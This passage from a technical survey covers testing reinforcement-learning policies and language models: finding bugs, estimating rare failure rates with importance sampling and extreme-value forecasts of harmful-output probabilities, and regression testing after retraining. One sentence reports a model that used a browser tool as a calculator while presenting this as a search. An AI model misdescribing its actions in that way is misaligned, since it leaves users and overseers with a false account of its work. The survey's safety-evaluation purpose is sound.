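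Jain and colleagues first search for runs that end in danger, then work backwards through each run to check which states were safe. Their algorithm, TarjanSafe, tries to build a safe alternative policy from each state. This is often easier than finding an optimal plan, because the alternative doesn't have to reach the goal and can loop forever through safe states.

In the experiments, the program settled almost all test states in a fraction of a second and found at least one fault in 86% of the dangerous runs. Nearly all of these runs contained exactly one fault. In an environment without randomness, a run can't contain more than one, because the agent can't return to safety once no safe policy exists. With random outcomes, the agent can return to safety by luck after one fault and then commit another. The program requires a model of the environment, and the policies tested were small networks,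 so its speed may not carry over to larger tasks.

Jain and colleagues also checked whether a policy could become safe by changing at most one decision per run. This gives a developer an idea of how small a repair could be. But this restricted search confirmed far fewer bugs than the unrestricted one and was no faster.

Their definition considers only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. If the truck's brakes have a one-in-a-million chance of failing at every attempt, no policy can guarantee that a moving truck will stop in time. The truck's state is then unsafe unless it can reach its goal first, and the definition does not count even reckless acceleration from an unsafe state as a fault. The probability-based definition that Eniser and colleagues use would still count it as one, because another policy would crash less often.

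For other objectives, there may be no single decision to blame. Steinmetz and colleagues describe two neighbouring states, each one step from the goal. The policy moves back and forth between them forever, and moves carry no penalty. Each move is acceptable by itself because the agent could still reach the goal on the next step, but it never does. The loss formula from the first section would give zero for both states, because its proof assumes that episodes end.

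### Training on bug states

Once testers have found bugs, developers can use them as starting points for further training. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, do this while the policy is still learning:

1. Before training, a program generates 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, each with a harder and an easier version.
2. At 50 points during training, it runs the current policy several times from both states in each pair. If the easier state earns less reward in every comparison, it joins the list of bugs. A state that fails several of these checks appears several times.
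3. Each new training episode starts either from a state on this list or from an ordinary starting state.

An episode starts from a bug with probability α(1 − Δ), where Δ is the average change in reward between successive episodes, after dividing all rewards by the largest. If the last four rewards were 10, 8, 10 and 9, the changes are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so Δ is about 0.17. With α = 0.5, about 42% of episodes start from a bug. When rewards fluctuate more, more episodes begin from ordinary starts, so that the policy does not forget how to handle them.

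Eniser and colleagues compared this with standard training on six tasks, with five runs of each method. They counted bugs among policies with similar average rewards, so that a difference in general skill would not decide the result. The new method clearly reduced bugs in Lunar Lander and Highway, and slightly reduced them in two grid games. Results were mixed for Bipedal Walker and a road-junction task. The new method produced high-reward policies somewhat less often than standard training did.

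This is modest evidence that training on bugs helps. The paper describes only one pool of state pairs per task, which is used both for the extra starting states and for counting bugs. Part of the improvement may therefore come from practice on the test states, and testing on a second pool kept out of training would show how much. Eniser and colleagues also warn that a policy can overfit when there are few bugs, so they lowered α to 0.35 in one of the grid games.

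*Generative Model-Based Testing on Decision-Making Policies* (2023) also uses failures from tests to repair policies, and reports larger gains in robustness than its baseline. It helps to remove unavoidable failures before such repairs, because an episode that starts one metre from the wall ends in a crash whatever the policy does.

### When there is no agreed right answer

All these methods assume that someone can tell which of two results is better. They don't need a definitive correct answer for each state and action, and Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out that there is none. For agents that carry out written instructions, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares only the final state, such as a booked meeting, and not the steps the agent took to reach it.

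It is harder to decide whether a failure is the policy's fault when people disagree about which results are good. One passenger may want a car to leave a large gap to the next vehicle, while another finds this too slow. The best value V∗ and the list of bugs then depend on whom the tester asks. Knott and colleagues dropped such situations from their cooking tests. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest testing basic requirements separately from finer aspects of performance. This also helps here because people agree more readily on basic requirements, such as that a car should not crash. But neither approach tests how the policy handles the disputed cases.

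Testers can also ask a person or a language model to judge each episode. Judges can assess qualities that nobody has written down as a rule, but they make mistakes, which matter most when bugs are rare. Suppose 1% of episodes contain a real bug, and a judge detects 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the good episodes. In 10,000 episodes, the judge reports 80 real bugs and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of the reports are correct. Asking several judges helps if their mistakes are independent, but two language models with similar training may well make the same mistakes. A model judge may also overlook the same problems as the agent it assesses, which is a concern for the audits of language-model agents discussed later.

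A judge's opinion that a policy failed is weaker evidence than a demonstration that it could have done better. If a person takes over the car in the same state, with the same controls and information, and repeatedly avoids the crash that the policy causes, that is strong evidence of a bug, and anyone can check it by repeating the runs. A person who only watches the recording and says the car should have braked earlier might be right, but might also be judging with information the policy didn't have, such as that a pedestrian was about to step out from behind a van.

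## Estimating how often the policy will fail

Once developers have separated bugs from unavoidable failures, they still need to know whether the policy fails rarely enough to use. To decide, they need the failure rate p, the probability that an episode from the operating distribution ends in a failure. Unavoidable failures count toward p because they do the same harm as failures caused by bugs.

The most direct method is to run the policy on n situations drawn at random from the operating distribution. A policy with failure rate p gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability

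(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If a policy fails with probability p on each independent run, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is about e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n runs without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles without one. The car is worth using only if it has fewer than 10⁻⁸ accidents per mile, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10⁸ miles without an accident. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 30 miles per hour, day and night, would need more than eleven years. If one accident happens on the way, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. (The paper's appendix puts the chance that 2/p runs miss every failure at more than 50%,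 but its own formula gives e⁻², or about 14%.)

Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. With n runs and a true failure rate of p, the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so a tester needs to see about 100 failures to measure the rate to within 10%.

The 3/n limit accounts only for sampling error. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a large test that also had another source of error. The company took real conversations with an older language model, removed the last answer and had a new model answer instead. The method could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. For more common behaviours, its estimates were off by a median factor of 1.5.

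A few predictions were much worse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but they report that it did so in 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not have removed.

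### A failure, the likeliest failure and the total

*Falsification* means finding any failure at all, as the search methods described earlier do. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from finding the failure most likely in real use and from estimating the probability that any failure occurs. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both falsification and probability estimation as sampling methods before turning to formal methods.

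*Adaptive stress testing* is a common way to find a policy's most likely failure. For example, the tested policy might fly a simulated aircraft while a second program controls the wind. For each gust, the second program receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the gust's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the flight ends safely. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms also maximizes the probability of the whole sequence, so the program scores highest when it causes a crash with the most probable sequence of gusts. It can look for that sequence using reinforcement learning or by searching a tree of possible gusts.

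Suppose the aircraft crashes after either one violent gust, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶, or three moderate gusts in a row, which have a probability of 5% each. The three gusts together have a probability of 0.05³ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, so a crash from moderate gusts is 125 times as likely as one from a violent gust, and a developer should probably look at it first.

However, the most likely failure can account for a small part of the total probability of failure. If a thousand other sequences that cause a crash each have a probability of 10⁻⁶, they add up to 10⁻³, eight times the probability of the three moderate gusts. Wind speed is also continuous, so any exact sequence of gusts has a probability of zero. The program then has to use probability densities, which can rank failures but don't measure how often they happen.

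Even so, testers can use a likely failure to decide where to sample. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* notes that approximate knowledge of the most likely failures may be enough, since random sampling around them also finds nearby failures.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* means testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, then correcting for this in the calculation. Let u(x) be the probability of situation x in use and t(x) its probability in the tests. Let c(x) be 1 if the policy fails in x and 0 otherwise. Then

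estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ over the n tests of [u(x)/t(x)] × c(x).

The fraction u(x)/t(x) is the weight of the test. A situation that is a thousand times as common in the tests as in use has a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure is the true rate. This is because each situation x comes up in the tests with probability t(x) and counts with weight u(x)/t(x), and the product is u(x). For the estimate to be unbiased, the tests only need some chance of reaching every situation in which the policy can fail.

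Suppose region A of the state space has a probability of 10⁻⁴ in use, and the policy fails in half of it. A tester draws 500 of 1,000 tests from A and the other 500 from ordinary use. About 250 tests fail, each with a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is

250 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ / 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵.

If the policy fails nowhere else, this estimates the true rate with a typical error of about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need about 10 million tests to be as precise.

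Suppose there is also a region B that nobody knows about, which also has a probability of 10⁻⁴ in use and where the policy always fails. The true failure rate is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The probability that the 500 ordinary tests all miss B is (1 − 10⁻⁴)⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. In that case the estimate stays at 5 × 10⁻⁵, a third of the true rate, and the tester can't tell from the results that it is too low, because the calculated error is still about 4.5%.

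In most of the remaining cases, one test falls in B. That test has a weight of 2, because ordinary situations are half as common in these tests as in use. The estimate is then about 2 × 10⁻³, nearly 14 times the true rate. The average over all these outcomes equals the true rate, although hardly any single estimate is close to it.

So an unbiased method can still give a badly wrong answer if the tester does not know where to look. If none of the 500 ordinary tests fails, the tester can more cautiously conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate outside A is at most about 3/500, or 0.6%. That limit is 120 times the estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and these tests cannot establish a tighter one for unknown regions.

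### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

A policy that rarely fails provides few examples of where it fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore use versions from earlier in training, which fail much more often. They train a small network on the training record to predict the probability f(x) that the policy fails from a starting situation x. The network also receives the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions, so it can distinguish weak versions from strong ones.

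To find a failure, the program draws 1,000 or 10,000 starting situations, runs the policy only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the policy fails.

To estimate the failure rate, it draws situations from the operating distribution and keeps each one with probability √f(x). A situation with f = 0.25 stays in half of the time, and one with f = 0.0001 stays in once in a hundred times. The program runs the policy on the situations it keeps and corrects the result with importance weights. The square root comes from minimising the variance, which depends on

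Σ over x of u(x)² × f(x) / t(x).

This sum is smallest when t(x) is proportional to u(x) × √f(x). If the policy always fails in one situation and fails 1% of the time in another equally common one, the best ratio is 10 tests of the first for each test of the second. With a ratio of 100 to 1, the second situation would get so few tests that a single failure there would change the estimate a lot.

Uesato and colleagues tested this on a driving policy that had to avoid the walls of a race track and on a humanoid robot that had to stay upright. The starting situation was the shape of the track for the driving policy and the initial pose for the robot. The numbers of runs needed to find a failure are medians over five trained policies. For the failure rate, the table gives the number of runs needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

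| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Saving | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving | 14-fold | 34-fold |

The savings of 198-fold and 3,100-fold are for finding a single failure. The running time to find one, including the time to train the predictor, was 27 times shorter for driving and 61 times shorter for the humanoid. The savings are much smaller for estimating the failure rate, because the tests have to cover every kind of failure instead of only the easiest one to trigger. The abstract claims savings of multiple orders of magnitude for both finding a failure and estimating the rate, which overstates the savings for estimation.

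Training had used fewer than 300,000 humanoid episodes, so even a random test as long as training would have had a fair chance of finding no failures. Such rare failures also make it hard to choose between versions of a policy. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy by random testing, 36 never failed, so they had no basis for choosing among those 36. Using tests chosen with the predictor, they found a version that was more than three times as reliable. The failure rate went up and down during training, so this was not just the latest version.

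*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a surrogate model to the tests run so far, uses it to choose the next ones, and refits it with the new results. The surrogate then guides importance sampling. This method does not need weaker versions of the system, so it helps when the tester receives a finished system without its training record. However, the method still has to find each failure region before it can sample there.

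### Do weak and strong versions fail in the same places?

The predictor is useful only if weak versions fail in similar situations to the final policy, though they can fail more often. If a weak version fails ten times as often in every situation, √f is about three times as large everywhere, so each situation still gets the same share of the tests. But if the final policy fails somewhere that the weak versions did not, the predictor may give that region a low probability of failure, which would create the same problem as in region B.

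In the two tasks, the assumption held well enough. Uesato and colleagues measured the true failure rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, and the predictor's estimates converged to those rates. If the predictor had neglected an important region, its estimates would have varied widely. This check is rarely available in practice, because a tester who can run 20 million random episodes doesn't need the predictor.

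The search experiments described earlier give mixed evidence for this assumption. The policies that Lin and colleagues compared shared many failures but also had isolated ones, and Biagiola and Tonella's surrogate model for driving missed most failures. We expect the assumption to fail most often when the final policy has learned something new. For example, a car that has just learned to overtake can crash while overtaking, but earlier versions that never tried to overtake left no record of such crashes.

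A tester can partly check this by training the predictor on only the first half of the record and measuring how well it predicts failures in the second half, where they are still common enough to count. If the policy fails in different situations in the second half than in the first, those situations may well change again.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside the predictor and, if plain sampling finds several failures, using its estimate. This takes at most twice as many runs as plain sampling alone. It protects against a poor predictor when failures are common, but not when the predictor overlooks a rare failure region that plain sampling would also miss. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to starting poses unlike any in the training record.

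### Working up from near misses

If the simulator reports how close each run came to a failure, a tester can estimate a small probability as a product of larger ones. This is called *subset simulation*. In cart-pole, suppose the pole leans by more than 4 degrees in 10% of episodes. Of those episodes, 10% go beyond 7 degrees, of those another 10% go beyond 10 degrees, and 5% of the last group end with the pole falling. The failure rate is then

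0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The tester first runs ordinary episodes and keeps the starting situations of the worst tenth. A program then makes small random changes to these and keeps a changed situation only if the pole still leans by more than 4 degrees. Once there is a full set of episodes at that level, the tester repeats the procedure with the next angle. With 1,000 episodes per level, the whole procedure takes 4,000 episodes. Plain sampling would find 0.2 failures on average in the same number of episodes.

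In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use subset simulation to estimate how often language models produce extremely long answers, scoring each answer by its length. They tested twelve models, including the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 answers. However, a program creates their prompts by converting random numbers into word fragments. They note that the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't show how often users would see such answers.

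The method also relies on near misses that lead towards the failure. Uesato and colleagues did not use it because their tests recorded only whether the policy failed. Even when a test scores how close the policy came to failing, the levels can steer the search away from some failures. If the pole also falls suddenly in a region where it otherwise hardly leans, the program may discard that region at the first level.

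### Extrapolating to a larger scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures at a scale beyond their tests. They use the *elicitation probability* of a prompt, which is the probability that the model shows a certain behaviour when it answers that prompt. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will almost certainly look harmless if the model answers it once. But if the highest probabilities rise steadily as the sample grows, a tester can estimate how high they will be in a much larger sample. The method has four steps:

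1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a small sample.
2. Convert each one into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score higher than ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this back into a probability.

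(In the paper, the last formula has the wrong sign for b.) The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, which describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. When the sample grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If ψ follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2%, even though the original sample may not have produced any failures.

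Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes far less computation than generating many answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the share fell to 72%.

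The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the others must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores produced forecasts with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude that were too low in 72% of cases, so using only the highest scores helped.

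Many small probabilities can also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, even though each prompt alone is very unlikely to cause one. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many prompts as the sample, but popular models answer billions of prompts. Both sets of prompts also came from the same distribution, so the results do not show how accurate the forecasts would be if the model's use changed.

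### Measuring the probability of a rare answer

Harmful instructions can take many forms, so the probability that a model writes one particular sentence can be much lower than the probability that it gives a harmful answer of any kind. Measuring the probability of a harmful answer takes many answers to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

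Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They alter the model's internal signals while it writes, which makes harmful answers more common, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. They also mix in some of the original model's probabilities, so that every answer it could give remains possible. Their estimates match those from plain sampling but require 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They can estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers.

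This requires access to the model's internal signals, so an outside tester can't do it with most commercial models. The result also applies only to the exact wording of the prompt. Harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so Angell and colleagues use extreme value theory to extend their estimates to new prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another way to estimate these probabilities and suggests using them in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

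### When the sample lacks a rare kind of situation

More precise probabilities don't help if the sample doesn't contain the most dangerous kind of prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyzed the forecast's errors mathematically and found that random noise makes a line through the ten highest scores overestimate the risk on average. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, where only 34% of forecasts were too low. But if a rare kind of input is missing from the sample, the forecast can be far too low.

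They also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, and predicted the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

The cause is easier to see in a gridworld where the agent has to reach a goal. Many traps appear in 0.15% of the layouts, and the rest have none. A sample of 96 layouts usually includes no layouts with traps, but a set of 1,920 includes about three on average. When the sample has none, the line describes only layouts without traps, just as the importance sampling estimate described only region A.

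Schwarzer and Niekum respond by changing the policy instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of layouts at random into a small sample and a larger set. They then adjust the policy to reduce the difference between the forecast from the small sample and the worst results in the larger set. In new gridworld layouts, their method reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14. Further training for reward alone had a similar effect, reducing it by a factor of 15. When they also corrected each forecast using its past errors, the factors were 52 for their method and 26 for further training for reward alone.

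A policy can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, training without a safeguard raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to over 0.5, while the forecasts improved. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this by making only adjustments that would lower a risk score. With this safeguard, the gridworld agent's worst loss compared with the best possible policy fell by more than two thirds.

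The training layouts have to include the rare ones, however. Schwarzer and Niekum tested only new examples of the kinds they had trained on, so their results don't show that the forecast would be accurate for a kind of trap left out of training.

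## Regression testing after a policy is retrained

An estimated failure rate applies to only one version of a policy. After retraining the policy, developers use regression tests to check whether the new version still handles the situations that the old one handled.

In ordinary software, programmers can skip most regression tests because they know which lines changed. Suppose a program has 10,000 tests, a programmer edits one function, and a coverage tool shows that only 40 tests run it. If the program is deterministic and nothing else has changed, the other 9,960 tests must give the same results as before. The programmer reruns the 40, and if one fails, the fault is probably in the edit.

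A list of changed weights doesn't help in this way. In the small network for the lava grid, the third neuron was n₃ = max(0, r − 3l). Suppose retraining changes only the 3 to a 1. At B, n₃ is now 2 and n₄ is still 1, so the agent walks right into the lava. The run from A stays the same, because l is zero along that row. We can trace this effect because the network has only four neurons and we know what l means. With a real network, the tester has to rerun the whole suite, and a failed test doesn't show which change caused it.

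### Equal scores, different failures

Suppose the old and the new version each pass 95% of 10,000 tests, so each fails 500. They may fail the same 500 tests, or the new version may fail 500 that the old one passed. A test that the old version passed and the new one fails is a *negative flip*, and the reverse is a *positive flip*. The scores reveal only the difference between them:

new passes − old passes = positive flips − negative flips.

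If the two versions have equal scores, there can be anywhere from 0 to 500 negative flips. If they failed independently, the old version would have passed 95% of the tests that the new one failed, giving 475 negative flips.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured flips between image classifiers. Two networks with the same design and training data, but different random initial weights, both classified 78.3% of the ImageNet test images correctly. They differed on 10.4% of the images, so about 5.2% were negative flips. If their errors had been independent, about 17% (0.783 × 0.217) would have been negative flips. At the same ratio, our two versions would have about 145 negative flips, even if the developers had changed only the random seed.

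### Why a new mistake can be worse than an old one

People who work with a system learn where they can rely on it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions for elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients, and the doctor still follows its advice.

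In an experiment to test this, paid participants judged 150 objects in a game, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice lost 16 cents, and working out the answer without the program earned nothing. Accepting all advice therefore earned an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. To make money, participants had to learn when the program was wrong, for example on blue squares.

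Halfway through the experiment, an update raised the program's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better if the update only removed errors, leaving the program wrong only on small blue squares. If it introduced new errors, they did worse than teams that kept the less accurate program. Part of this loss is temporary, because participants could learn the new pattern of errors, but a driver who supervises an automated car might die in a crash before learning it.

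Bansal and colleagues also define a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved predictions of which hospital patients would die, but the compatibility score for one type of classifier was only 40%.

### Flips in language models

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports figures for five updates of open language models, and the table gives their ranges. The last column is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong, whereas Yan and colleagues divide the number of such errors by the total number of test images.

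| Test set | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25% to 29% |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29% to 47% |
| GSM8K (simpler maths) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3% to 24% |
| MATH (harder maths) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5% to 55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10% to 25% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10% to 14% |

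On MMLU-Pro, the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, or 63 of 3,000 questions. But the new model got 365 questions wrong that the old model had answered correctly, so it must have correctly answered about 428 that the old model had gotten wrong.

These models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they answered the multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. On GPQA they did little better than guessing, so many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Larger models that are nearly always right have fewer lucky guesses to lose. For instance, Qwen2.5 solved about 91% of the GSM8K problems, and its successor got only 2.6% of those wrong.

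Developers who use a commercial model can't always choose when it changes. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, asked five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to identify toxic texts, using four prompts. They treated every pair of versions as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong.

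The same update could help one prompt and harm another. On a set of online comments, one update lowered the accuracy of the simplest prompt from 76.7% to 67.1% and raised that of a prompt with two examples from 73.3% to 77.4%. (The paper's text gives this gain as 5.1%, which does not match its table.) So a regression test has to record the prompt as well as the model. However, 959 of the 1,000 comments were harmless, so a program that called everything harmless would have scored 95.9%, more than any of the models. Changes in accuracy on this dataset therefore mostly reflect how readily a model calls a comment toxic.

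Because so many individual predictions change, Ma and colleagues recommend setting separate thresholds for groups of similar cases, known as *slices*. In a set of discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set. A single threshold for the whole set could miss this pattern, and a rule that no prediction may change would block almost every update.

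### Tests that pass only some of the time

Many policies choose actions at random or act in random environments, so the same version can pass a test once and fail it the next time. If a policy passes each of 100 tests 90% of the time, it passes the whole suite with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 times in 100,000 runs. A rule that every test must pass would reject practically every version, including the one already in use.

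Single runs also produce false flips. If a test passes 90% of the time under both versions, it passes with the old one and fails with the new one in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of comparisons. A suite of 100 such tests therefore shows nine negative flips on average, even though no pass rate has changed. A tester can estimate the rate of false flips by comparing two runs of the old version.

The usual solution is to run each test many times and set a threshold for its pass rate. Suppose the tester requires 80 passes in 100 runs. A policy with a true pass rate of 90% misses this threshold only about once in 1,000 attempts. The threshold reliably detects a large drop, since a version whose rate has fallen to 70% reaches it only about 2% of the time. It often misses moderate drops, and a version at 80% still reaches it more than half the time.

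To compare the two versions directly, let p₁ and p₂ be their pass rates on the same test, each measured in n runs, and let p be the average of the two. Then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n).

If the true rates are equal, z exceeds 2 only about 2% of the time. Suppose the old version passes 180 of 200 runs and the new one 164. The rates are 90% and 82%, and z is 0.08/0.035, or about 2.3, so the new version is probably worse. With 45 and 41 passes in 50 runs the rates are the same, but z is only about 1.2, and the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from p₁ to p₂, a tester needs about

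n = 8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each version. A drop from 90% to 80% takes about 200 runs, and a drop from 90% to 88% takes about 3,900.

If a tester compares 100 tests in this way, about two of them will exceed z = 2 by chance. Raising the limit to 3.3 reduces the chance of any false alarm in the whole suite to about 5%, but detecting real drops then requires more runs.

When each version runs once on every test in a large suite, the tester can use the flips instead. With b negative and c positive flips, z = (b − c)/√(b + c). If 10,000 tests produce 60 negative and 40 positive flips, z is 2. For the same pass rates, the formula for separate samples would give only about 0.65, because it doesn't account for both versions running on the same tests. But z is 0 even with 500 flips in each direction, so the tester should also look at the individual negative flips.

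Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a slow decline. If each release is allowed to score one point lower than the last, the score can fall ten points over ten releases without failing the comparison, so testers also need to compare each version with a fixed reference.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used repeated runs to separate real changes from noise in language models. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but 15.3% of the questions became reliably easier for the model and 12.7% reliably harder. For half of the changed questions, the share of correct answers moved by at least 90 percentage points, for example from ten out of ten to one out of ten, which is far too much for chance. (For a second update, from Llama 3 to 3.1, the paper gives two incompatible totals of changed questions,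 426 and 591.)

For the Llama update, Cacioli also compared the repeated runs with a single run. Of the 329 questions that appeared to flip in the single run, 83 had not changed reliably. Of the 425 questions that had changed reliably, 179 did not flip in the single run. Part of this disagreement comes from the settings, because the single run used each model's most likely answer and the repeated runs drew answers at random. A tester should use the same settings as the finished product.

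### Training that keeps old successes

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during retraining. One way is to give more weight to examples that the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that this made updates more compatible on medical, credit and criminal-justice data, at first with little loss of performance. When Yan and colleagues tried it on images, it gave only a small improvement on ImageNet and raised negative flips from 7.77% to 11.07% on a collection of plant and animal photos.

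Their own method, *focal distillation*, trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs, with more emphasis where the old one was right:

training loss = classification loss + sum over examples of w × distance(new output, old output).

The weight w was 6 for examples that the old network classified correctly and 1 for the rest. Training therefore pushes the new network to copy the old one's correct answers more strongly than its mistakes. The table gives results for a small network trained twice on ImageNet.

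| Training of the new version | Error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| more weight on the old version's successes | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| copying all the old outputs equally | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| both versions average 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Averaging works best because the random differences between networks partly cancel out, but every answer takes 16 times as much computation. When the new version was a larger network, focal distillation reduced negative flips from 4.89% to 2.92% but lost about 0.7 of the 4.4 points of accuracy gained from the larger network. It helped little when the new version also had to learn 500 additional categories, reducing negative flips only from 8.05% to just over 7%.

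For language models, Cacioli reports that Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) reduced negative flips by up to 40% with an adapter trained for compatibility between versions. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes two other approaches, which are to limit the negative flip rate during training, or to keep the old model and choose between the two models' answers for each input. Sheng and Lu tried the second approach by sending the 10% of requests that seemed most at risk back to the old model. In three examples, accuracy changed by only +1.8, 0 and −0.3 points, because the old model also gave wrong answers where the new one would have been right. They picked the warning signals after seeing the results, so a developer should expect worse results.

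All of these experiments judged each answer separately. If a retrained policy acts differently in 1% of states, and these are spread evenly, about 63% of its 100-step episodes contain at least one changed action. Many of these changes will be harmless, but some will lead to states that the old policy never visited, where copying its actions in familiar states gives no guidance. The retrained policy may also still pass a test but fail slightly altered versions that the old policy passed. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats this loss of robustness after an update as a separate kind of regression. Rerunning slightly altered versions of important tests helps detect it.

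### Why one policy's failures make a poor suite for the next

A regression suite made up only of failures found by the search methods described earlier is biased in favor of the new version. The old version fails every test in it, so the new version can't do worse. Using only tests that the old version passed creates the opposite bias, because the new version can't do better.

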